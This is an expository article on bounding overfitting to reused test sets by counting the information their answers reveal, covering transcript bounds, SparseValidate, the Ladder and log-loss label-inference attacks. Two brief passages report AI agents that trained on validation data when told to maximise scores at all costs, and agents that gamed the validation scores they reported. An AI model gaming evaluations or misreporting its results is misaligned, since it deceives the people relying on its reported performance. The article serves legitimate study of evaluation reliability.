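# Bounding overfitting to a reused test set by the information its answers reveal

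## Why scores on a reused test set can mislead

A test set, or holdout, is a collection of labelled examples that the developers of a machine-learning model keep out of training and use to measure how well the model works. The examples may be photographs labelled with the animal they show, or emails that someone has sorted into spam and ordinary mail. A model's score is the share of these examples that it labels correctly. Developers want to know the model's true accuracy, which they cannot observe. It is the probability that the model correctly labels a fresh example from the same population as the test set.

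A test-set score is a good estimate of true accuracy if a developer finishes a model, scores it once and stops, but few developers work that way. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists common ways of using a test set repeatedly, including tuning a model's settings, selecting its input variables and deciding when to stop training. Each score then influences the next version of the model, so scores can rise while true accuracy stays the same.

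The gap is a model's test-set score minus its true accuracy. No finite sample matches its population exactly, so some gap is inevitable, and it can be positive or negative. A large positive gap, which makes the model look better than it is, is called overfitting to the test set. The analyst is the person or algorithm that submits models and sees the answers. Each submission is a query, and a query is adaptive if the analyst chose it based on earlier answers from the same test set.

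Suppose a developer has a spam filter whose true accuracy is exactly 80%. Eight kinds of borderline message each make up 2% of the mail, and the filter is right half the time on each kind. The developer scores the filter on 10,000 test messages, then scores eight more versions, each of which reverses the filter's verdict on one borderline kind and changes nothing else. The reversed verdicts are also right half the time, so all nine versions have a true accuracy of 80%. Their test scores still differ slightly because, among the 200 or so test messages of each kind, the reversed verdict happens to be right slightly more or less often than the original. The developer then builds a tenth version that keeps every reversal that raised the score. Its true accuracy is still 80%, but its test score will be about 80.45% on average, and the developer will mistake the extra 0.45 percentage points for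 progress.

### Models fixed in advance

Suppose first that the developer has one model and chose it without any knowledge of the test set. The test set consists of n examples drawn independently from the population, and the model is either right or wrong on each. Roth (2017), in *Adaptive Data Analysis*, treats this as estimating the bias of a coin: each example is a toss, and the chance of heads is the model's true accuracy (Roth works with the error rate, which comes to the same thing). How far the share of heads can stray from the coin's bias is a textbook question. The usual answer is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* has the general version, for sums of any independent bounded quantities. For a model's score it becomes

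P(|gap| > α) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nα²)

The left side is the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than α in either direction. To get a usable figure, set the right side equal to the failure probability one will tolerate, β, and solve for α:

α = √( ln(2/β) / (2n) )

With 10,000 test examples and a failure probability of 0.05, α is 0.0136, so the score lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with probability at least 95%.

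The proof's use of independence matters for the rest of the subject. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the model is right on example i and 0 if it is wrong. Roth's notes bound the chance of a large total by looking at exp(λ(Z₁ + … + Zₙ)), where λ is a positive number to choose later. This quantity becomes enormous when the total is large, and a non-negative quantity can only rarely be many times its average. The average is easy to control because the Zᵢ are independent. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the average of a product of independent terms is the product of their averages. Each of those averages depends only on the true accuracy, and the best choice of λ gives a bound that shrinks exponentially in n.

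Now suppose the developer has k models, all of them fixed in advance. The union bound is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their chances. It needs no independence between the events, which is fortunate, since models that share a test set have related scores. Adding up k copies of Hoeffding's figure gives at most 2k · exp(−2nα²) for the chance that any of the k gaps exceeds α. Solving as before,

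α = √( ln(2k/β) / (2n) )

which is the same relation that Nikolov and Lucas (2018), in *Adaptive Data Analysis via DP*, state as a required sample size. For ten models and 10,000 examples it comes to about 1.7 points. The number of models sits inside a logarithm, so the figure grows slowly: 2.3 points for a thousand models, 3.0 for a million. Hoeffding's exponential is what makes this possible. Chebyshev's inequality, an older tool that uses only the variance of the score, gives 2.2 points for one model, 7.1 for ten and a useless 71 for a thousand.

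The bound covers all ten models at once, so the developer may look at all ten scores and report the highest. The 1.7 points already account for this choice. Only the list of candidates has to be fixed in advance, meaning that it must not depend on the test set. A model built years after the test set was collected still qualifies if nothing about the test set influenced its design.

### Where the argument fails for the tenth model

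The developer of the spam filter could have written down the first nine versions before collecting any test messages, but the tenth depends on the scores of those nine. The union bound still holds, since it applies to any events. However, it requires adding ten numbers, one for each version, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer gives the number for the tenth.

Hoeffding's inequality requires Z₁, …, Zₙ to be independent and each to have an average equal to the true accuracy. The tenth version meets neither condition. Whether it is right on message 17 depends on which reversals it contains, and the scores that determined those reversals depend on the other 9,999 messages too. The average of the product therefore no longer equals the product of the averages. Each Zᵢ also doesn't average 80%, since the expected score is 80.45%. Nikolov and Lucas identify the same two problems, the loss of independence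 and a possible bias in the estimate.

The proof still fails if we take the nine scores as given. Doing so fixes the tenth model, but it also restricts the sample to draws of 10,000 messages that produce those scores. If reversing the third borderline kind raised the score, then the sample contains more messages of that kind on which the reversal is right than on which it is wrong, so it is biased in the tenth model's favour. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where a team that changes its model after seeing a score makes the model depend on the test data, however innocent the change.

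The gap can be small even when the proof fails, and 0.45 points is well within the 1.7 that ten fixed models would allow. The evidence from practice is mixed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) cites Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of overfitting to a reused test set, while *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, reports little sign of substantial overfitting. In the worst case, though, adaptive choice leads to much larger errors than fixed choice. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reports that when an analyst receives exact averages, the largest error grows like √(log k / n) for k fixed queries and like √(k/n) for k adaptive ones.

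The textbook remedy is to use fresh data for every adaptive choice. A developer who cannot collect more data can split the test set into k equal parts and score each model on a part not yet used. Each model is then independent of the examples used to score it, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again, but with n/k examples instead of n. The table compares the resulting bounds with those for fixed models, given 10,000 examples in total. Each entry is in percentage points, and with probability 95% no model's gap exceeds it.

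| Number of models | Fixed in advance, each scored on the whole test set | Chosen adaptively, each scored on its own part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 73 |

Splitting the test set guards against any dependence, even dependence too weak to matter much. A developer who wants to reuse the whole set needs a way to measure how strong the dependence is.

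### Bits of information about the sample

Bits are a natural measure of how much a test set's answers reveal. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities, and the answer to a yes-or-no question can provide it. Two bits are enough to decide among four such possibilities, and b bits among 2ᵇ.

The tenth spam filter depends on the test set only through the answers to eight yes-or-no questions, which are whether the reversal for each borderline kind raised the score. Those answers contain at most eight bits, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tenth versions, and the developer could have written out all of them before seeing any test message. The 10,000 messages only determine which of the 256 the developer ends up with. Nobody designed any of these versions around message 17 or any other quirk of this sample, so one could suit the sample unusually well only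 by chance. With only 256 versions, none is likely to suit it very well.

At the other extreme, suppose a coin flip decides each label in a test set of 10,000 examples, so that no model has a true accuracy above 50%. A model that scores 100% on this test set must encode every label, which takes 10,000 bits. An analyst who has learned only eight bits about the labels has far too little information to build it.

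The risk of overfitting depends on what the answers reveal, and the number of queries can be a poor guide to that. In an example that Smith concedes is contrived, two queries are enough for an analyst to overfit completely. The analyst first asks for the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, designed so that the far decimal places of the average encode the entire dataset. The analyst then asks for the average of a function that equals 1 on exactly those data points and 0 everywhere else. This second average is 1 on the sample but close to 0 in a large and varied population. A model's accuracy reveals far less, because on 10,000 examples it can take only 10,001 values, so an analyst who receives accuracies needs many more queries to do comparable damage.

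### Where the question came from

Statisticians ran into this problem long before machine-learning leaderboards existed. In 1983, David Freedman simulated a common routine in regression, which fits an equation to predict one variable from others. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009) describes his data as a table of 100 rows and 51 columns, with one column as the variable to predict and the other 50 as predictors. Every number was random noise, so there were no real relationships to find. Freedman fitted the regression, kept the predictors that looked promising, and fitted it again to the same data with only those. The second regression appeared to show real relationships.

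In *Freedman's paradox*, Alexej (2017) reran the simulation 1,000 times, each time keeping the predictors whose p-values in the first regression were below 0.25. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if no relationship exists.) The p-value for the regression as a whole averaged 0.50 in the first round, as expected with pure noise, but 0.011 in the second, well below the usual 0.05 threshold for claiming a discovery. The second-round test assumes that the analyst fixed the list of predictors beforehand, but the list came from up to fifty keep-or-drop decisions based on the same 100 rows, which is a lot of information to take from so small a sample.

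Confidence intervals become unreliable in the same way. Lukacs and colleagues ran a smaller version with 20 noise predictors and 40 rows, and used a standard stepwise procedure to choose among the predictors. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 41.9% of the time.

Most of the remedies that statisticians developed deal with one round of selection followed by one known procedure. Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Aaron Roth sought a guarantee that would hold over many rounds, however the analyst chooses each query. In a 2014 paper, they asked how many adaptively chosen queries one can answer correctly from n examples. Exact averages can fail after about n queries. Dwork and colleagues showed that slightly perturbed answers can stay accurate for a number of queries exponential in n, though their method takes impractically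 long to run. They borrowed the technique from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member. Smith credits the start of the field, now called adaptive data analysis, to this paper and one by Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, who established limits on what any such method can achieve.

In a 2015 paper, the same six authors applied the idea to test sets and called their method the reusable holdout. The analyst may do anything with the training data but can reach the test set only through an algorithm that controls the answers. In one version, if a model does about as well on the test set as on the training data, the analyst learns only that the two agree; otherwise the algorithm returns an estimate with some random noise in it. Dwork and colleagues also gave a second argument, which needs neither noise nor privacy theory.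 It starts from the observation that b bits of answers can form at most 2ᵇ different sequences.

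## Bounding the gap by counting possible answer sequences

Eight yes-or-no answers could lead the developer of the spam filter to at most 256 different tenth versions. For any analyst, the number of possible answer sequences likewise limits the number of possible final models, so the union bound can cover all of them at once.

### The proof

Suppose an analyst receives k accuracies, one after another, from a test set of n examples and then chooses a final model. The sequence of answers is the analyst's transcript. The final model depends on the transcript, the training data and the analyst's random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network. The training data and random choices are independent of the test set, so the proof can treat them as fixed, and then only the answers can change what the analyst does. If the chance of a large gap is at most 5% for every possible training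 set and every outcome of the random choices, it is also at most 5% overall. Dwork and colleagues handle randomised analysts in the same way.

A possible transcript can be written down without consulting the test set. For k = 3, it might be 80.12%, 80.07%, 80.31%. If the analyst were given these answers, whatever the real scores were, they would determine every model after the first, which is already fixed. The answer 80.12% determines the second model, 80.07% then determines the third, and 80.31% then determines the final model. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, call this final model the counterfactual hypothesis for the transcript. It doesn't depend on the test set, so it counts as a model fixed in advance, and by Hoeffding's inequality its gap exceeds α with probability at most 2 · exp(−2nα²).

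An accuracy on n examples has n + 1 possible values, from 0/n to n/n, so k accuracies can form at most (n + 1)ᵏ sequences, or transcripts. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) counts transcripts this way. Three accuracies on 10,000 examples allow about a trillion transcripts. Most would never occur in practice, since similar models don't score 12% and then 97%, but including them only makes the count larger.

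The real run produces one of these transcripts, so the real final model is one of the counterfactual models. If its gap exceeds α, then at least one model on the list has a gap above α. The union bound limits the chance of that to the sum of the individual chances:

P(|gap of the final model| > α) ≤ (n + 1)ᵏ · 2 · exp(−2nα²)

This argument avoids the difficulty with the tenth spam filter because it does not take the observed scores as given. For each transcript, the sum above uses the chance that its model has a large gap on an ordinary random sample, including samples that would have returned different scores. That chance is at least as large as the chance that the model has a large gap and the transcript also occurs, so the sum cannot understate the risk.

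Let δ be the failure probability that one will tolerate for the whole analysis. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for α shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|gap of the final model| ≤ √( (k · ln(n + 1) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

With k = 0, this is Hoeffding's bound for a single model. Only answers the analyst received before choosing the final model count towards k, so that model's own score doesn't count unless the analyst goes on to use it.

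### The same bound in bits

The accuracies matter to the proof only through the number of sequences they can form. If an analyst's answers amount to b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ transcripts, and 2ᵇ takes the place of (n + 1)ᵏ:

|gap of the final model| ≤ √( (b · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Feldman and colleagues note that their argument extends in this way to any form of access that limits the number of bits revealed. Bertran and colleagues state the result for any finite list of descriptions, provided that the list is drawn up before anyone sees the test set and that each description determines one model without reference to the test set. A description can be a transcript, or a short written summary from which someone else builds the model. Its description length is the number of bits needed to pick it from the list.

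An accuracy measured on 10,000 examples can carry up to log₂(10,001), or about 13.3, bits. The table gives the resulting bounds for a test set of this size and a failure probability of 0.05.

| Accuracies received before the final model | Bits they can carry | Bound on the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 66 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 133 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1,329 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 13,288 | 67.9 |

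To keep the gap under 5 points, an analyst can receive at most about 67 bits, just enough for five accuracies. The bound for 1,000 answers is useless because it would allow a model that scores 90% to have a true accuracy of 22%, when flipping a coin achieves 50% on any two-class problem. A bound this loose is expected, since 1,000 answers can carry 13,288 bits, more than enough to write out all 10,000 labels.

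A larger test set lowers the bound on the gap, but slowly. Keeping the gap under 5 points after 100 reported accuracies takes about 249,000 examples, roughly 25 times as many as after five.

The tenth spam filter's eight bits limit its gap to 2.1 points, provided that the developer decided beforehand to keep exactly those reversals that raise the score. If the developer were free to use the nine accuracies in any way, the bound would be 6.6 points.

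The bound barely grows when extended to every model submitted along the way. The first model depends on no answers, the second on one and the third on two, so k submissions can produce 1 + (n + 1) + … + (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ different models. The last term makes up nearly all of this sum. For ten adaptively chosen models, the bound that holds for all ten gaps at once is still 6.6 points.

That is worse than the 5.5-point bound from splitting the test set into ten parts. With 10,000 examples, splitting gives the smaller bound for up to 244 models, at which point both bounds exceed 33 points. Counting transcripts therefore helps little when the analyst wants full-precision accuracies. It helps more when each answer carries fewer bits. For example, a hundred yes-or-no answers give a bound of only 6.0 points.

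A sharper inequality for single models also tightens the bound. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a true accuracy of 50%, where scores vary most from sample to sample. Bertran and colleagues replace it with a version that depends on the model's score, without changing the counting. For a model that scored about 94% on 5,000 images, this reduced the uncertainty from 4.7 points in either direction to 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 above. With 10,000 examples and ten accuracies, the same method lowers the bound on the gap from 6.9 points to 3.6 for a model that scores 95%.

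### Any unlikely event, not just a large gap

A large gap is only one of the things that can go wrong when an analyst reuses data. In their 2015 paper on holdout reuse, Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of the argument, their Theorem 9. Let S be a random dataset, and let A be a procedure that examines S and returns one of N possible outputs. For each output y, let R(y) be the set of datasets on which the analyst's next step would go wrong if the analyst had seen y. Suppose that, for every y fixed in advance, the chance that S falls in R(y) is at most β. Then

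P(S falls in R(A(S))) ≤ N · β

The proof is a union bound. If S falls in R(A(S)), then it falls in R(y) for at least one of the N possible transcripts y. For each fixed y, this has probability at most β, so the probability that S falls in R(A(S)) is at most N · β. With b bits of feedback, N is at most 2ᵇ, and the bound becomes 2ᵇ · β.

To recover the bound on the gap, let y be the transcript and let R(y) contain the test sets on which the corresponding final model has a gap above α. Hoeffding's inequality then gives β, and this is the only step in the proof that requires independent examples. Theorem 9 holds for any random dataset, including a series of daily prices in which each day's price depends on the previous day's, as long as the analyst knows a valid β for a fixed analysis.

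Suppose a researcher asks ten yes-or-no questions about a dataset, uses the answers to choose a significance test, and runs the test on the same data. If there is no real effect, a test fixed in advance with a threshold of 0.05 would raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Ten bits of feedback can multiply this probability by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves no guarantee. To restore the 5% guarantee, the researcher must divide the threshold by 1,024 and accept only p-values below about 0.00005. If the test statistic follows a normal distribution, the result must then lie 4.06 standard errors from zero instead of the usual 1.96, which a large effect can still achieve. Smith obtains roughly the same factor of 2ᵏ for several ways of measuring k leaked bits.

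A contrived test can reach the factor of 1,024. The researcher divides all possible datasets into 1,024 equally likely groups, uses the ten questions to find out which group the real dataset belongs to, and then runs a test that raises an alarm whenever the data fall in that group. Any one of these tests, fixed in advance, would raise a false alarm once in 1,024 times, but the one the researcher chooses after seeing the answers always raises one.

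The fifty keep-or-drop decisions in Freedman's regressions can carry 50 bits. By the same calculation, the second regression would need a p-value below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, instead of 0.05, to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### Adding up bits over several steps

Most analyses combine several kinds of feedback, and their description lengths add. If one step has N₁ possible outputs and the next has N₂, together they have at most N₁ · N₂, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. This holds even when the first answer determines which question the analyst asks next, because the reply still has at most N₂ possible values. If the step after these has a failure probability of β for every fixed pair of outputs, Dwork and colleagues bound its overall failure probability by N₁ · N₂ · β. Further steps add more factors.

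Suppose a developer with 10,000 test examples sees three accuracies, receives twelve yes-or-no answers and learns which of eight candidate models scored highest. The accuracies reveal up to 39.9 bits, the yes-or-no answers up to 12 and the name of the best candidate up to 3. The total is at most 54.9 bits, so the final model's gap is at most 4.6 points. The total doesn't depend on the order of the steps.

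Older theories of overfitting don't let an analyst add up bounds across successive analyses in this way. Several of them rely on stability, which measures how much an algorithm's output changes when its input changes slightly. Dwork and colleagues point out that even if an analyst runs several algorithms that are each stable in this older sense, the combined procedure can be unstable.

The bits revealed by each answer add up, but the bound grows only with the square root of their total. The first ten accuracies raise it from 1.4 to 6.9 points, while going from 90 to 100 accuracies raises it from 20.4 to 21.5. Early answers therefore weaken the guarantee most, and an analyst who has already used a large budget of bits has only a weak guarantee left.

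### Conditions for the bound to hold

The list of possible answers must be finite and fixed before anyone sees the test set. Accuracies always meet this condition, but other scores may not. A model's average loss, for instance, depends on the model's confidence as well as its correctness, so it can take far more values than an accuracy. A loss between 0 and 1 printed to 15 decimal places could carry about 50 bits, nearly four times as many as an accuracy on 10,000 examples. With unlimited precision there would be no bound, and Smith's two-query attack exploits this.

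The number of answers must also be fixed in advance. Bertran and colleagues warn that the union bound becomes invalid if someone picks the query limits after seeing the transcript to make the result look good. An analyst who doesn't know when the work will end can still get a valid bound by dividing the failure probability δ among the possible stopping points beforehand. One way is to assign δ/2 to stopping after one answer, δ/6 after two and δ/(k(k + 1)) after k, since these shares add up to δ. This loosens the bound only slightly, from 6.9 to 7.1 points after ten accuracies.

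The bound holds only if the analyst learns about the test set solely through the answers. If information arrives any other way, the counterfactual models are no longer independent of the sample, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them. For example, a model whose training data included all 10,000 test examples could score 100% on its first submission. With no earlier answers to count, the formula would put its true accuracy above 98%, however poorly it did on new examples. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) describes leakage and contamination as the most pressing concerns in evaluating generative AI.

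Such leaks are hard to rule out with language models, because their training data may include a public test set. Bertran and colleagues faced this problem when they used AI agents to develop models. They kept the validation examples, which served as the reused test set, out of the agents' workspace. On tasks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they also banned pretrained models, whose training data might have overlapped with the validation set. They concede that the small gaps they observed don't fully rule out leaks, and suggest using data collected after the language model's training ended.

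The same researchers also deliberately gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. On several tasks, they made memorisation more rewarding by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. The agents often trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Counting the scores these agents received would have missed nearly all the information they used.

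The count must also include less obvious leaks. An error message from an evaluation server that names the example on which a model crashed is an answer, and so is a colleague's remark that the model does poorly on blurry pictures. The proof assumes that a human analyst's behaviour, like a program's, depends only on the answers and on things unrelated to the test set. Reading a paper that reports scores on the same test set breaks that assumption unless the analyst adds those scores to the transcript.

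Finally, the count must include every query whose answer could have influenced the final model, and published results include only a fraction of them. A developer who tried 100 models and reports five scores might quote a bound of 5.0 points when the correct figure is 21.5. For ImageNet, Feldman and colleagues estimate that tuning and experiments across many studies have probably added thousands of queries to the hundreds of published results. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the bound is 33 points after 1,000 accuracy queries and 74 after 5,000. Actual overfitting seems much milder, since the best models also did well on a newly collected test set.

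Automated research makes unreported queries more common, because an agent may score hundreds of models in one run. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes agents that use one validation set both to guide their search and to select the final model, and identifies this reuse as a cause of overfitting that grows with the length of the search. It cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of tasks based on Kaggle competitions, in which agents won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often when the experimenters chose the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. These figures overstate the harm from reuse, because choosing by test score also rewards luck on the test set, and because some agents had gamed the validation scores they reported themselves.

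### Why the type of model doesn't matter

The b-bit formula closely resembles an older family of results named after Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. An Occam bound fixes a language for describing models and covers every model that can be described in at most b bits. *Rip van Winkle's Razor, a Simple New Estimate for Adaptive Data Analysis* calls it a folklore theorem that, with high probability, all such models have gaps of order √(b/n) or less. The proof again uses Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over at most about 2ᵇ models.

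Occam bounds fail for modern neural networks if the description has to list the network's weights. A network with 100 million weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes 1.6 billion bits, whereas with 10,000 test examples the bound already exceeds 50 percentage points at about 7,200 bits. Counting transcripts avoids this problem by describing the network through the test set's answers, which are enough to reconstruct every weight given the training data, the training program and the random choices. Those three are independent of the test set, so they add nothing to the length of the description, and a network of any size built after five accuracies were reported has a description of 66 bits. Dwork and colleagues draw the parallel with Occam's razor, in which a short hypothesis is less likely to overfit. In adaptive analysis, they add, a short output also makes later analyses safer because it reveals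 less about the data.

Another classical approach limits the class of models the analyst may choose from. If the class is simple enough, every model in it has a small gap at the same time, so it doesn't matter whether the analyst chooses adaptively. The usual measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models in the class can label in every possible way. This approach gives no useful guarantee if the class can fit any labelling of the test set, because some model in it then scores 100% by memorising the labels.

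The transcript argument holds even if the analyst can choose from all possible models. One of those models has memorised the test set, but the analyst can submit it only if one of the possible transcripts leads to it. With 66 bits of answers, the transcripts lead to at most 2⁶⁶ models, all determined before anyone draws the test set. The chance that any of them scores more than 5 points above its true accuracy on the test set is below 5%. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that each model is either right or wrong on each example, so the models can be short formulas, giant networks or tables of memorised answers. The proof requires only that the list of models exists and that its length has a known limit, so nobody has to write out the list or know how the analyst makes decisions.

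## Releasing less information with each answer

The transcript bound depends on how many answer sequences are possible. The organiser of a test can reduce that number, and so lower the bound, by limiting what the evaluation server returns, without knowing anything about the analyst.

### Rounding the scores

A server that rounds accuracies to whole percentages has 101 possible answers instead of 10,001. Each answer then carries at most 6.7 bits instead of 13.3, and the bound after 100 answers falls from 21.5 to 15.3 points. The table gives the bound for other levels of precision, again with 10,000 test examples and a failure probability of 0.05.

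| Form of each answer | Possible values | Bits per answer | Bound after 100 answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision accuracy | 10,001 | 13.3 | 21.5 |
| Nearest tenth of a point | 1,001 | 10.0 | 18.6 |
| Nearest whole percentage | 101 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Nearest five points | 21 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Rounding scores to whole percentages loses little information that is useful to the developer. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, chance typically moves its score on 10,000 examples up or down by about 0.4 points, so the decimals mostly reflect which examples happened to be in the test set. The decimals are more useful for comparing two nearly identical models, because the choice of examples affects both scores in much the same way.

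Rounding does not help, however, if it is too fine. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes Kaggle's practice of rounding scores to five decimal places. Possible accuracies on fewer than 100,000 examples are more than 0.00001 apart, so this rounding hides no information about them. Blum and Hardt also prove that if the rounding step is at most 1/√n for n test examples (one percentage point when n is 10,000), a deliberate attack can still cause an error of order √(k/n) after k submissions, as it can with exact scores. Rounding reduces the number of bits each answer adds, but that number does not fall as more answers are given.

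### A single score that reveals many labels

Some metrics reveal far more than accuracy does. Log-loss, a common choice in competitions, applies to models that give a probability for each possible label. It is the average of −ln(p) over the test examples, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A perfect model has a log-loss of zero, and confident mistakes raise it steeply.

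*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that one exact log-loss can reveal every label in a test set. Suppose a test set has five examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and an attacker submits 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12 as the probabilities of label 1. Each is p/(p + 1) for a different prime p. The probability given to the correct label is p/(p + 1) if that label is 1 and 1/(p + 1) if it is 0. Multiplying these probabilities across the five examples gives a fraction whose denominator is always 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912 and whose numerator is the product of the primes for the examples with label 1.

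If the server returns a log-loss of 0.747014, the attacker can undo the average and the logarithm to find that the product is 165/6,912. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, the second, third and fifth examples have label 1 and the other two have label 0. No other labelling fits, because every whole number has only one prime factorisation. The attacker needs no model and never looks at the examples.

With more examples, the products soon become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. In simulations with standard 64-bit numbers, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered every label from one score for up to ten examples, but never for more than 47. By probing five labels per query, they recovered all 25,000 labels in a test set of film reviews with 5,000 queries, using about 53 milliseconds of computing time.

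Recovering 10,000 coin-flip labels by probing five at a time takes 2,000 scores. A 64-bit score carries at most 64 bits of information, so even a faster attack can't be sure of recovering all the labels with fewer than 157 scores.

A small error in the reported score doesn't stop the attack, because log-loss has no upper limit. An attacker can choose probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that different labellings produce scores further apart than the error. Aggarwal and colleagues could still recover 12 labels from a single score with an error of up to 0.01, 8 labels with an error of up to 0.1, and 6 with an error of up to 1.

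*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) reports a similar attack that Whitehill carried out in a real competition. Contestants sorted cervical scans into three categories, and could submit predictions for 512 test images up to five times a day. Whitehill probed four and later six images at a time, and gave each category a probability of 1/3 on the images not yet probed. Those images added a known amount to the log-loss, which Whitehill subtracted before checking which of the 3⁶ = 729 possible labellings of the six probed images matched the remainder. This revealed all 512 labels in fewer than 100 submissions. Whitehill reached a log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 contestants without training a model. The organisers based the final ranking on a larger test set, where Whitehill fell to 225th.

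Six labels with three possible categories each carry 9.5 bits. An accuracy on 512 images can carry at most 9.0 bits, and usually carries far fewer because most scores fall within a narrow range. An organiser has to cap log-loss as well as round it to limit what it reveals. Competition servers often require every probability to be at least 10⁻¹⁵, which keeps the log-loss between 0 and 34.5. A capped log-loss can carry up to 21.7 bits at five decimal places and 11.8 at two, which is slightly less than an accuracy on 10,000 examples can carry.

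Aggarwal and colleagues suggest two other defences: changing some labels at random before scoring, or scoring only a random subset of the examples. A fixed subset gives little protection, because an attack that Whitehill demonstrated in simulation works without knowing which examples the server scores. Whitehill recommends basing final rankings only on examples that the server has never used for feedback.

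### Paying only for failures

A hundred yes-or-no answers carry 100 bits only if every sequence of answers is possible. An organiser who stops answering after a few failures rules out most sequences. This is the idea behind SparseValidate, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in their 2015 paper on holdout reuse.

The organiser sets a budget of m checks and a budget of B failures. The analyst may submit any function of the test set that returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure, and receives its value. Once either budget runs out, the server stops answering.

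Consider what the analyst knows when submitting check number i. The answers so far form a string of i − 1 zeros and ones with at most B ones. If the failure budget has already run out, the missing answers can be filled in as zeros. The number of possible strings is therefore

ℓᵢ = C(i − 1, 0) + C(i − 1, 1) + … + C(i − 1, min(i − 1, B))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose that every check the analyst might submit at this step would fail with probability at most βᵢ if it were fixed in advance. Theorem 27 in the paper states that the check the analyst actually submits then fails with probability at most ℓᵢ · βᵢ. The proof applies Theorem 9, the general transcript argument, to a list of ℓᵢ transcripts.

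With 1,000 checks and five failures allowed, there are about 8.3 trillion possible transcripts, so recording one takes about 43 bits instead of 1,000. For a model chosen after all the checks, this lowers the bound on the gap from 18.7 points to 4.1. Each extra pass adds almost no bits, so with a million checks and five failures, a transcript still takes only 93 bits and the bound is 5.8 points. Each extra failure adds more, because the transcript has to record when it happened. With 1,000 checks and 50 failures, a transcript takes 282 bits and the bound is 10.0 points.

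Suppose a developer states an accuracy for each new model, and a check fails if the test score is more than 5 points below it. If the statement is true and the model was fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of failure at about 2 × 10⁻²². Even multiplied by the number of possible transcripts, this bound is less than two in a billion at the thousandth check. When a check fails, the developer can therefore be almost certain that the stated accuracy was too high.

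A check need not involve a score. Dwork and colleagues give the example of selecting variables separately on the training data and the test set, then checking whether the two selections overlap substantially. Transcript counting allows this because it assumes nothing about the check except that it returns one bit.

The disadvantage is that the analyst doesn't learn the right answer from a failed check. Thresholdout, the version of the reusable holdout that adds random noise, returns an estimate when a check fails. SparseValidate can do so too, but the estimate reveals more information. If each of the five failures in 1,000 checks also came with a score rounded to a whole percentage, a transcript would take 76 bits and the bound would rise from 4.1 to 5.3 points. Dwork and colleagues note that keeping a separate dataset for these estimates would often be more economical.

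### The Ladder

Competitors want to see scores as well as passes and failures. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this purpose, using a proof that also relies on rare events. They describe it in terms of a loss to be minimised, which translates directly into accuracy. The organiser chooses a step size η, and the leaderboard handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the model's score on the test set.
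2. If it exceeds the displayed score by more than η, or if there is no displayed score yet, round the new score to the nearest multiple of η and display it.
3. Otherwise, display the old score again.

With a step size of 5 points, models that score 71.2%, 74.8%, 76.1%, 79.9% and 80.4% appear as 70%, 70%, 75%, 75% and 80%. The second and fourth developers see no improvement, even though both models scored higher than all earlier ones.

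The Ladder aims to keep the displayed score close to the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far. Blum and Hardt measure how well it succeeds by the leaderboard error, which for k submissions is

max over t ≤ k of | (highest true accuracy among the first t models) − (score displayed after submission t) |

The proof shows that every possible transcript has a short description. The displayed score stays the same unless a submission beats it by more than η, so the description needs to record only which submissions changed it and the new score each time. Since the displayed score rises by at least η with each change and can't exceed 100%, it changes at most 1/η + 1 times.

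For t submissions, log₂(2t) bits are enough to record when a change happened, and log₂(2/η) bits are enough for the new score. Another log₂(2t) bits give the length of the transcript. Adding these up and simplifying, Blum and Hardt conclude that every transcript has a description of at most

B = (1/η + 2) · log₂(4t/η) bits.

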